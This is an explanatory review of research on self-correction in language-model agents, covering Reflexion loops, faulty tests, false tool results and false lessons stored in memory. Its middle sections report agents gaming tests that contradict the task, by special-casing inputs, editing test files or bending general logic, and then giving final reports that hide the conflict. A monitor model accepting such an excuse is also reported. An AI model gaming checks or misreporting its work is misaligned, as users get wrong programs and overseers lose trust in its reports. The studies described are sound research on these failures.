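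Reitich worked out what GPT-4's GSM8K totals imply about individual answers. With the answer key, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 195, so it fixed exactly four. Without the key, it fell to 183 after one round of self-correction. Since only nine answers were wrong at the start, it must have changed between 8 and 17 answers from right to wrong, but the totals don't show how many of the nine it fixed.

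Huang and colleagues also argued that a method using several responses should have to beat a majority vote among the same number of responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated GSM8K problems for two rounds used nine responses and scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

### Did the prompts cause the losses?

Liu and colleagues replied in 2024 that models can correct themselves if the prompt is neutral and the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) is zero. With a neutral prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.92% to between 76.00% and 76.49%, depending on whether the model gave its verdict or its reasons first. A gain of at most about half a point hardly justifies revising, but the result suggests that the prompt caused most of the drop to 38.1% that Huang and colleagues saw on this benchmark after one round.

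The reply also doesn't explain all the losses. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature zero, and one of their prompts only asked the model to verify whether its answer was correct. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question out of 200, but Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 41.5% after two rounds.

Changing the prompt often moves the two rates in opposite directions. In the 2024 experiments by Yang and colleagues, a prompt that urged Llama3-8B-Instruct to criticize its GSM8K answers raised CS from 44.9% to 47.9% but lowered CL from 91.7% to 77.7%. By the formula, that lowers the limit from about 84% to 68%, below the model's starting accuracy of 71%. A prompt that encouraged confidence raised CL and lowered CS.

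### Results from newer models

Some recent models do gain from reviewing their own work. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models without outside feedback and found an overall improvement on every benchmark. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found more mixed results across 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and for 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests causal inference.

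Both works count how many answers changed in each direction, which Huang and colleagues' accuracy figures don't show. The two middle columns in this selection are shares of *all* questions.

| Source | Model and task | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 17.9% | 0.0% | 75.6% → 93.6% |
| Stav and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 14.5% | 0.4% | 78.6% → 92.7% |
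| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 12.8% | 13.3% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| Stav and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 15.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Zhang | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 28.9% | 3.3% | 17.4% → 43.0% |
| Zhang | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 9.9% | 3.3% | 79.5% → 86.1% |
| Zhang | Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 3.7% | 4.9% | 89.3% → 88.2% |

The SAT results are the best evidence that self-correction can work. In SAT, a logic problem, the model must assign true or false to each variable so that the whole formula is true. Finding such an assignment is hard, but checking one is straightforward, so a model can reliably evaluate its own answer. The models changed almost none of their right answers to wrong ones.

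Stav and colleagues found a similar pattern within BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Gains tended to be larger on tasks whose answers two language models rated as easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65).

The gain on HLE, an exam of expert-level questions, looks less like correction. DeepSeek V3.1 first got 13.5% of the questions right, but revising lost more than 60% of those right answers, leaving only 5 points. Its accuracy still rose because it had far more wrong answers to retry than right ones to lose. You'd expect this pattern if the model were largely guessing again.

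In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved much like the Rust agent without tests. One player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others, and there is no rule for judging whether a clue is right. The model changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models improved, so lacking a clear verdict doesn't always lower scores.

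Llama-3.1-8B made the largest gain in the table, on GSM8K, but the second pass may have partly made up for a poor first prompt, a problem Huang and colleagues had found in earlier work. The model's starting accuracy of 17.4% is suspiciously low, given that the older Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 71.0% on the same benchmark in Yang and colleagues' tests. Revision fixed 381 answers but still broke 44, or 19.1% of those that were right at first.

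### Revising several attempts and then voting

Voting across several attempts can make up for a revision process that is unreliable on any single attempt. In *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote eight independent solutions to a mathematics problem and put each through four rounds of rewriting, self-criticism and correction. The method then used the most common final answer.

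On MATH500, a set of competition problems, this raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B to 58.0%, compared with 29.4% for a plain vote over eight solutions. The stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained less, from 79.0% to 81.6%. Individual corrections were unreliable, and for some models and rounds they broke more answers than they fixed. Voting offset much of this damage because a mistake in one solution rarely appeared in most of the others.

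In one geometry problem, the correct answer was 28 degrees, and five of the eight solutions ended there. Another had reached 28 by the second round but changed to 112 in the fourth, and the model did not catch the error when it criticized its own work. In one of the five successful solutions, the model's self-criticism included an equation that would make the angle −34 degrees, but the model did not use it and arrived at 28 again.

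The comparison isn't fair, however, because the method used far more computation. Each solution needed 12 further calls to the model, so the method made 104 calls per problem, while the plain vote made eight. Bilal and colleagues report the extra computation but didn't test the plain vote with the same amount. Self-criticism also contributed little of the gain. Without it, the rewriting and correction steps brought Qwen2.5-1.5B to 55.6% on MATH500.

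In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) started with nine problems from the AIME mathematics contest that an 8-billion-parameter model couldn't solve even by a vote over 128 attempts. They then let the model check and rewrite its solutions for many rounds, continuing even after a check passed, and took a vote across parallel runs. The model solved five of the nine. One solution took 80 rounds and about 10 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

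Their theory applies the same recurrence to one problem at a time. The final accuracy doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, so a model that starts high can lose accuracy and one that starts near zero can gain it. The vote helps further, because right answers are all the same while wrong ones tend to differ. If 30% of the runs end at the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong ones, the right answer wins the vote.

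### Where the recurrence fails

The formula matched the accuracy curves that Yang and colleagues measured over five rounds, but they tested it only without outside feedback. It also relies on assumptions that don't hold for many agents.

It treats CL and CS as constant. An agent presumably fixes its easy mistakes first, so CS should fall as the harder ones remain. Yang and colleagues found both rates nearly constant for Llama3-8B-Instruct, but this may not hold elsewhere. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) gives some indirect evidence that harder mistakes are less likely to be corrected. Weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of the stronger DeepSeek, possibly because the stronger model's remaining errors were deeper.

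The formula also assumes that the prompt includes only the model's latest answer. But Reflexion keeps notes on earlier failures, and Self-Refine keeps every draft. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that wrong drafts in the prompt can make the same errors more likely in later drafts. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined over repeated refinement, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent solutions steadily improved.

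The rates can also change with the prompt. Reitich asked a model to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When Reitich added material from another model to the prompt to help with the revision, the number rose to 100. A developer who measures CL and CS with one prompt can't assume they will hold with another.

The stopping rule also affects the result. In the calculation for agents A and B, the evaluator judges every answer again in every round, whereas Reflexion stops once the evaluator accepts an answer. With the same rates and Reflexion's stopping rule, agent A would still end at about 86%, but agent B would end at about 67% instead of 37.5%. Stopping protects many of B's right answers from later false alarms, although B would still do better to submit its first answer.

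That calculation assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent from one check to the next, which isn't true of a consistently wrong test like the median test in the first section.

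## When the target itself is wrong

An agent can get past an evaluator's random errors by resubmitting the same answer. If the evaluator wrongly rejects a right answer 30% of the time, independently on each check, that answer will pass within three tries 97% of the time. But the median test from the first section always rejects the right function, so an agent can pass it only by writing a wrong one.

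When the target is wrong, the chance that a right attempt passes (t in the earlier notation) is 0. The precision ceiling is therefore also 0, however good the model is. J falls below zero as soon as any wrong attempt passes, and any answer that passes must be wrong.

Optimizing harder against such a test makes the agent more likely to return a wrong program. Suppose an agent writes the right program 95% of the time, and one in five of its wrong programs passes the faulty test. If it samples again after each failure, it has a 1% chance of passing per attempt and about a 10% chance over ten attempts. It will usually run out of attempts and report a failure, which at least warns the user. An agent that reads the test's output and revises toward it may pass with a wrong program on the second or third attempt.

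### Three trials with a faulty test

In a slightly longer version of the median example, the task is still to average the two middle numbers of an even-length list, and the test still requires the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to be 2.

1. The agent averages the middle numbers and returns 2.5, which fails. Its reflection points out that the expected value is a number from the list and blames the averaging.
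2. The agent returns the upper middle number, 3, which also fails. Its reflection keeps the new approach but proposes taking the lower number.
3. The agent returns 2, which passes, and it reports success.

Both reflections fit the test results, and the second correctly predicts what will pass. The agent's mistake is not comparing the test with the task in either reflection. By the end, it has a failure as evidence against averaging and a pass as evidence for the lower number, so the wrong program looks better supported than the right one ever did.

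The agent could have handled the conflict in other ways:

| Response | Result for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Result for 10, 20 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply: always return the lower middle number | 2 | 10 (wrong) | Passes |
| Special-case: return 2 for this list and average otherwise | 2 | 15 (right) | Passes |
| Report: keep averaging and tell the user about the test | 2.5 | 15 (right) | Fails |

Complying does more damage than special-casing because it gives wrong answers for most even-length lists instead of just one, even though special-casing looks like the most dishonest response. Reporting is the best response, but a Reflexion loop gives the agent no way to do this. An agent that keeps the right program uses up its trials and ends with the same result as an agent that couldn't solve the task.

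### Experiments with tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such conflicts deliberately. It took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench, and used a language model to alter the tests. One version changed a single expected value, as in the median example. The other added a copy of a test with a different expected result, so that the two tests contradicted each other. Eight models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures. Their instructions were to stop and explain if a test was inconsistent with the task, so any pass violated those instructions.

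GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one changed value. It passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests. On SWE-bench, the models committed more violations on tasks whose original versions were easier, so difficulty doesn't explain the violations.

Some violations came with a plausible reason. One task was to stop a program from using an outdated setting called "db" in favor of "database", but the altered test required the old setting to override the new one when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to satisfy the test and justified it as backward compatibility. Another model, acting as a monitor, accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task, and the reflection that attributes the problem to the averaging could also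 be either an excuse or a misunderstanding.

Allowing several submissions increased the violations. Averaged over the models, it raised the pass rate from 80% to 83% on the original SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on those with contradictory tests.

Instructions made a large difference on the short problems. GPT-5 passed 92% of the LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests when the prompt told it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but 1% when a stricter prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. With the strict prompt, o3, another OpenAI model, still passed 33%. On SWE-bench, the strict prompt only lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Letting the models end the run by flagging the task for a human helped more. It lowered the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

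### Have newer models stopped doing this?

Many have, at least on simple tasks. Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, gave 44 model versions 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. In one task, the function had to recognize palindromes, but the fifth test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The agents passed the contradictory test, or edited the test file, in 64.4% of 2,640 runs. The rate depended heavily on the version:

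| Family | Last version before July 2026 | Violated the task | Newest version tested | Violated the task | Mentioned the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Sonnet 5 | 80% | Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 92% |
| GPT | GPT-5.5 | 100% | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 87% |
| Gemini | 3.5 Flash | 100% | 4 Argon | 13% | 57% |
| Qwen | 3.7 Plus | 68% | 3.8 Max | 17% | 97% |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 67% | V4.1 Flash | 43% | 85% |
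| Kimi | K2.6 | 83% | K3.1 Pro | 90% | 17% |

The last column covers the newest version. It comes from a keyword search of the agents' final reports. The search missed some reports that mentioned the conflict.

Nearly all the agents that violated the task could have solved it, since their code passed the four correct tests in 99.1% of those runs. In 982 of the 1,700 violations, they wrote a special case for the contradictory input. In most of the others, they distorted the program's general logic, as the median agent did.

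The newer models may be better at recognizing this kind of test, and a low violation rate here doesn't guarantee one elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 never broke the rules in these tasks, but it cheated 11.2% of the time in *CheatBench* (2026), which covers a wider range of situations.

One could also fairly object to calling all this cheating. The agents were instructed to follow the specification, but they were also told that the task would be accepted only when all tests passed. An agent could reasonably conclude that the tests showed what the user really wanted, since real tests often contain requirements that the description leaves out. DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned this way in an earlier experiment from *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026), when it called the tests "the source of truth".

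Ozer and Nti tested this explanation by adding a sentence that gave the specification priority and told the agent to leave a contradictory test failing and report it. None of the seven models violated the task in 280 runs, although five of them had done so in 88% of comparable runs without the sentence. Statements about acceptance can have the opposite effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and 30 of 68 violated the task even though the instructions still forbade it. Only 4 of 68 did so in a comparison group that didn't receive the statement, but those agents also worked in teams and had no teammates' code to read.

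Unclear priorities can explain why an agent satisfied the test, but not why it failed to tell the user about the conflict. The model's reasoning identified the conflict in 97% of the 467 violations that Ozer and Nti examined, yet only 30% of the final reports explained it clearly. Kimi K3 explained it clearly in 70 of its 83 violations, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of its 120. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a temperature converter that gave 210°F for 100°C instead of 212°F, and told the user that it preserved a "calibration expectation". In such cases, the model's reasoning had identified the program as wrong, and only the user had reason to be confident in it.

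In a loop, the agent also receives repeated messages that it has failed, which might add pressure to comply. The evidence for this is weak. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, a message about three earlier failures raised violations from 68% to 86% among three models, but across the 44 versions a similar message raised them only from 64.7% to 67.2%.

### Faulty tests that nobody planted

Faulty tests also occur by accident. For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI selected 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The 59.4% with serious flaws fall into three groups:

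- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too *narrow*. They enforced details of one particular solution. One task asked for a diagram tool to read type hints, and the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions. A working solution without that function fails immediately.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too *wide*. They checked for behavior that the description didn't request. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
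- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

A correct solution could pass the tests in these two examples if it happened to use the expected name or fix the other two faults, so the targets aren't strictly wrong. But the effect is much the same for an agent that can't see the tests, because its correct solution fails every time and the agent can't tell why from the task.

Passing such a test may not show much skill either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

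*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) estimates how many correct solutions such tests reject. It used a language model to find and relax tests that checked details the task left open. On the flagged tasks, 61% of the solutions that had failed only the evaluation tests passed after this change.

Agents also write faulty checks for themselves. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents wrote checks from the specifications of 291 tasks. On 15% to 27% of the tasks, their checks rejected a program that met the specification. Stricter checks can catch more violations but also raise more false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol's checks caught violations on eight percentage points more tasks than GLM-5.3's, but they also raised false alarms on eight points more.

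*Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes a case closer to the median example. An automatically generated test typed into a web page before the page was ready, so the text disappeared. The agent made the test pass by bypassing the page's normal input handling, even though a real user wouldn't have typed that fast. The paper attributes the misbehavior to the specification rather than the agent.

### Tools that return false results

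A search engine or calculator can mislead an agent in the same way as a faulty test, because the agent treats its output as evidence of what is right. Many tool failures are easy to spot because they produce error messages, which made up 24,510 of the 177,700 tool results logged in *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The agent gets no such warning when a false result looks normal.

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared agents that had the same prompt and tools but received true results, false results or no results. The false search results were paragraphs from the wrong pages. The false calculation results were off by about 10% for whole numbers and by at least 0.5 for decimals, and they stayed the same when the agent repeated a calculation.

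| Model and task | True results | No results | False results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The HotpotQA scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer on a scale of 0 to 100, and the GSM8K scores are the percentage of problems solved correctly. In every row, the agent did much worse with false results than with none. Some of the loss probably came from agents that never reached an answer, since GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 allowed steps when its search results were false.

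The harm depended on whether the false results continued. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 39.1 on HotpotQA when only the first search returned false results, but it scored 9.5 when every search returned a wrong page on a related topic.

Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, studied the milder case, where at most one tool result per problem was false. For instance, a solver might return only one of an equation's two solutions. The sample was small, at 31 mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 100% to 81.5%.

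A compulsory review before the final answer restored both models' accuracy to 100%. When the review was optional, accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%, apparently because the agents often didn't check. They did some kind of check in 91% of runs with the compulsory review, but in only 69% and 75% of runs with the two optional tools for checking results. They used the tools themselves in only 7 of 54 runs and 19 of 55. With the compulsory review, each model distrusted a true result in one of 31 runs, but neither lost a right answer because of it.

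This recovery was easier than it would often be in practice. The problems were simple enough to solve without a tool, and an agent that repeated the falsified call received the true result, as happened in 11 of the 55 runs with compulsory review.

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on HotpotQA while falsifying 30%, 50% or 70% of the tool results. One was a prompt warning that tools may be unreliable. The other requested each result twice and withheld it unless the two replies largely matched. The table shows the change in F1.

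| Remedy | Model | 30% false | 50% false | 70% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | +4.9 | +2.9 | +5.7 |
| Skeptical prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | +3.2 | +4.6 | +1.4 |
| Matching replies | Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 | +3.6 | +5.9 |
| Matching replies | Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.8 |

The skeptical prompt helped a little, but Qwen2.5-7B failed more often in runs where its first step contained more expressions of doubt.

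The matching rule let no false results through in the Qwen2.5-7B runs, yet it helped only modestly there and made Llama-3.1-8B perform worse. With 70% of the results false, the rule accepted only 106 of 1,279, so Qwen2.5-7B had to answer mostly from memory. At that 70% rate, the rule raised Qwen2.5-7B's success by 27.4 points on questions the model could answer without tools and made almost no difference on the rest. Llama-3.1-8B could answer even less from memory, scoring only 2.9 with no search results.

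The rule could filter out the false results because two requests for the same result rarely went wrong in the same way. It wouldn't catch the false calculator, which gives the same wrong value both times.

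## How a failed attempt becomes a false lesson in memory

The median agent drew a false lesson from a faulty test, but an agent can also draw one from a correct verdict. Suppose an agent fails to put a mug in a coffee machine. The verdict "failed" is correct, but it doesn't show whether the agent picked up the wrong object, went to the wrong place or typed a command the simulator couldn't read. The reflection model has to supply the cause, and Reflexion doesn't check whether it is right.

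### From a verdict to a lesson

The record of a failed attempt is often consistent with several causes, and the reflection model picks a plausible one. Memory stores this guess and the fact of the failure without distinguishing them, so the next attempt follows a plan based on the guess. If that attempt also fails, the model may attribute the failure to how the actor carried out the plan and keep the plan.

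Even an oracle can't prevent false lessons, because it judges only the agent's attempts, not its explanations for why they failed. Finding one faulty action among 30 would take about five well-chosen yes-or-no questions, since each answer can at best halve the list of possible explanations. A "fail" verdict on the whole attempt doesn't narrow that list, because a mistake in any of the 30 actions would produce the same verdict.

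The record of the attempt contains more evidence than the evaluator's verdict, but the model that reads the record is usually the one that made the mistake. Dong and colleagues note that such a model rarely contradicts a false tool result that looks normal.

An early study, *Self-Contrast* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), suggests that diagnosis is the weak step. The researchers had a model review its answers to GSM8K problems with no outside evidence. They called a reflection "invalid" if a wrong answer stayed wrong, "valid" if it became right, and "toxic" if a right answer became wrong. They also had the model review each answer several times and classified the feedback by hand.

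| Feedback across repeated reviews | Invalid (269) | Valid (48) | Toxic (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the real error consistently | 0.4% | 43.3% | 0% |
| Mostly named a false error | 0.8% | 0% | 31.1% |
| Changed from one review to the next | 45.3% | 47.5% | 65.4% |
| Saw nothing to fix | 53.5% | 9.2% | 3.5% |

By these figures, the model reliably found the real error in only about 22 of its 317 wrong answers, and it corrected all but one of those. More than half of the valid reflections lacked a reliable diagnosis, so many of those corrections were probably luck.

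Reflection works much better when the model knows what went wrong. Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, showed nine models the correct answer to each question they had missed, had them write a reflection, and then removed the answer from it. Every kind of reflection raised accuracy, and detailed explanations helped more than general advice. Accuracy couldn't fall, though, because the models retried only the questions they had missed. An agent that knows only that it failed has to reflect without seeing the correct answer.

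### Frozen memory in Reflexion's logs

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) looked for false lessons in the public logs of the original Reflexion project. The logs cover 134 ALFWorld tasks, with up to 15 trials each by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They call it *memory confabulation* when the agent stores a false diagnosis and keeps acting on it, even though the simulator restates the correct task at the start of every trial.

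They first measured how often the agent repeated itself. A reflection counts as a near-copy if its text is at least 0.85 similar to any earlier reflection on the same task, on a scale where 1 means identical. Then

repetition rate = near-copies after the first reflection / all reflections after the first.

If an agent writes five reflections and three of the last four are near-copies, the rate is 0.75. Dixit and colleagues call the memory "frozen" when the rate is at least 0.5.

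Of the 50 tasks that needed at least one reflection, 16 had frozen memory. Those 16 took an average of 7.6 trials to solve, compared with 1.5 for tasks with more varied reflections. The rank correlation between repetition rate and number of trials was 0.81, but this is partly due to how repetition is measured. Each reflection is compared with all the earlier ones, so a longer run has more chances of a match, and a task solved after one reflection has nothing to compare.

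A repeated reflection can still be true, so Dixit and colleagues also checked whether each one named the object in the task. None of the 121 reflections on the 16 frozen tasks did so. In the most striking case, the task was to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. In some other tasks, the reflections named the right destination but the wrong object.

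Checking whether a reflection names the object, such as a mug, is a crude way to judge its lesson. A reflection can name the mug and still misdiagnose the failure, or it can give useful search advice without mentioning the mug.

### Wiping the memory

To test whether frozen memory was simply a symptom of hard tasks, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo, wiping the agent's memory before each trial and allowing up to ten trials. The agent solved two tasks on the first trial, both of which involved examining an object under a lamp. With memory, it had needed seven and eight trials to solve them. It did not solve the other 14. Dixit and colleagues conclude that false memory delayed the two lamp tasks and that the agent could not do the rest.

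The table shows this test alongside the repairs they tried.

| Setup | Solved within ten trials | Reflections naming the right object | Average repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logs | 0 in the published total, 12 in the individual results | 0 of 121 | 0.64 |
| Memory wiped | 2 | None written | None |
| Reflection must quote the failed step | 2 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Program extracts the failed actions | 3 | 134 of 156 | 0.10 |
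| GPT-4o mini with ordinary reflection | 2 | 142 of 142 | 0.53 |

The first row has a serious inconsistency. The published total for the original agent is 0 out of 16, but for each task the same table lists a trial on which the agent solved it, and 12 of those trials fall within the limit of ten. If the individual results are right, the original agent solved ten of the 14 tasks that supposedly exceeded its ability. Wiping the memory would then have helped with two tasks and hurt with ten.

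There was no fresh run of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ordinary reflection, so differences in the setup or model version could explain why the new runs did worse. The two lamp tasks are still decent evidence that stored reflections can delay an agent, because the agent solved both within two trials in every rerun. But two tasks are too few to estimate how many failures false memory causes.

The individual results also cast doubt on the count of 0 out of 121. It's hard to see how an agent could solve all 16 tasks while every note in its memory named the wrong object. One possible explanation is that the old logs numbered the tasks differently from the task files Dixit and colleagues used to identify the right objects. The notes about a tomato would then have come from a task that involved a tomato. Some notes named the correct destination, which is weak evidence against this explanation, but Dixit and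 colleagues don't report a check that would rule it out.

### Feeding back the failed action

Dixit and colleagues blame binary, pass-or-fail feedback for the false diagnoses. In WebShop, a simulated online store with this kind of feedback, 55 of 67 tasks had frozen memory. More than half of the reflections there described a symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, but not which size, color or price requirement the item failed to meet. On HumanEval, where the agent sees which test failed, only 4 of 23 problems had frozen memory.

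This comparison is suggestive at best, since shopping and programming differ in much more than their feedback. The gap between ALFWorld's 16 of 50 and HumanEval's 4 of 23 could be chance. The HotpotQA results aren't comparable, because "frozen" there means the agent never answered the question correctly in seven trials, and the listed repetition rate of 0.059 seems to be the share of wrong answers that it corrected from one trial to the next.

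The repair gives the ALFWorld agent feedback closer to a failed test. A short program searches the record for actions that got the response "Nothing happens" and actions the agent kept repeating, then adds them to the reflection prompt. The model then has to explain a specific event, such as a failed attempt to put the mug in the coffee machine, instead of finding the failure on its own.

With this change, 86% of the reflections named the right object and the repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent solved the two lamp tasks and a third, where it had been following a search route that didn't fit the room. The new evidence led it to look for a different lamp. But the new prompt also repeats the task and includes an instruction to name exact objects, which could account for much of the 86%.

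On the four frozen HumanEval problems, the program extracted the failed test and the type of error. The agent solved two of the four both before and after the change, but not the same two. It lost one it had solved before, apparently because the new prompt disrupted an approach that worked. It gained one on its first attempt, before it had written any reflections, so the repair was not the cause. (The paper's text lists this problem as a failure, but its table lists it as solved.) The average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44 only because two problems no longer needed reflections, and it rose on the other two.

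Specific feedback helps only if it is correct, since the faulty median test is specific too.

A newer model, GPT-4o mini, fixed one part of the problem. With ordinary reflection, it named the right object in all 142 of its reflections, but it still repeated itself and solved only the two lamp tasks. It also made new mistakes. In one task, it wrote its lessons as numbered lists and, in nine consecutive trials, sent lines from those lists to the simulator as commands. GPT-4o mini is now an old model too, so these results don't show how current agents behave.

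### Lessons from bad luck

More recently, Nakayashiki (2026) tested 11 models in October 2026 to isolate the case where the verdict is right but the lesson is wrong. In each of the 256 invented tasks in *Lessons from Luck*, an agent could use either of two tools, one clearly more reliable than the other. The previous run had used the better tool, which happened to fail. A model wrote a lesson from that run, using the instructions of ReasoningBank, a memory system for agents. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the full success record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run.

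The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with this lesson in memory, but only 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note in its place. Both groups knew about the failure and had the same records, so the lesson caused the difference. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no such effect.

After a backup tool that had worked in 309 of 365 runs failed once, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should switch to the other tool when the first one fails during a run. That advice was sensible for the situation it described, but in the next run the model cited it as a reason to *start* with the other tool, which had worked in only 196 of 365 runs. After a similar failure, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that about one failure in eight runs was normal and that the choice had been sound.

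After the chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time with its own lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Most of the effect came from tasks whose records didn't state that failures were independent. In those tasks, a recent failure might mean the tool was broken, so switching wasn't clearly a mistake. When the records did state that failures were independent, the effect was about 4 percentage points instead of 18.

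ReasoningBank's instructions may be part of the cause. After a failure, they tell the model to work out why the attempt failed and how to prevent it next time, which assumes that the agent did something wrong. When Nakayashiki tried a neutral instruction that let the model say that nothing needed to change, the models chose the worse tool only 3.1% of the time. But all the failures in this experiment were harmless flukes, so it doesn't show whether the neutral instruction would also stop a model from learning about a tool that really had broken.

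### How often do agents store their own mistakes?

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured this in simulated customer service by looking for lessons that recommend or excuse a mistake the agent had just made. In the paper's example, the rules forbid paying for a reservation change with a travel certificate. After the payment is refused, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try the certificate again.

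On retail tasks with at least one failed run, 22% of the lessons that an agent wrote about its own work were of this kind. The share fell to 5% when two different models attempted each task, a third wrote the lessons, and the first two both had to approve them. But in a separate test, the reviewers also rejected 18% of the correct lessons.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether these lessons do any harm. They chose new tasks for which the agent had retrieved a lesson known to be false, and changed only that lesson.

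| Memory | Agent repeated the mistake | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| False lesson kept | 50% | 40% |
| False lesson removed | 30% | 55% |
| False lesson corrected | 20% | 65% |

This is a cleaner causal test than wiping the whole memory, because everything else in the prompt stayed the same. Each row covers only 60 runs, all on tasks selected because a false lesson had appeared. Even on these tasks, the agent made the same mistake in 30% of runs without the lesson. A false lesson therefore makes a mistake more likely, but the agent would often have made it anyway.

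### Lessons that outlive the task

Reflexion's notes apply to one task, so a false note can do only limited damage. Many newer agents keep their lessons for months or share them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a service always returns an error with a certain setting. The agent then avoids that setting forever, so it never collects the evidence that would prove it wrong.

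ExpeL, an extension of Reflexion, turns experience from many tasks into a shared library of general rules. Dixit and colleagues argue that a false rule in such a library would do more harm than a false reflection because the agent applies it everywhere. They didn't test this. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared the success rates of ExpeL and other designs on new ALFWorld tasks after ten rounds of learning.

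| Model | No memory | Reflexion | ExpeL | Temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 29.3% | 46.7% | 7.2% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.7% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 97.3% |

With the rule library, Llama, the weakest model, lost three-quarters of its successes, while the stronger models gained a lot. Reflexion beat the agent without memory for all three models, so reflection did much more good than harm here. The results don't prove that false rules caused Llama's losses, since a weak model might also misapply true ones.

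The last column shows the design Wang and colleagues propose. The agent keeps records of its attempts, writes new guidance for each task when that seems useful, and discards the guidance afterward. When they changed this design to store the guidance, Llama's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 54.7% to 26.7%. Deleting a false rule later may not undo the damage, because the agent can infer the rule again from records of attempts that followed it. Wang and colleagues found associations between old and new guidance that fit this explanation, but they haven't shown that the old guidance caused the new.

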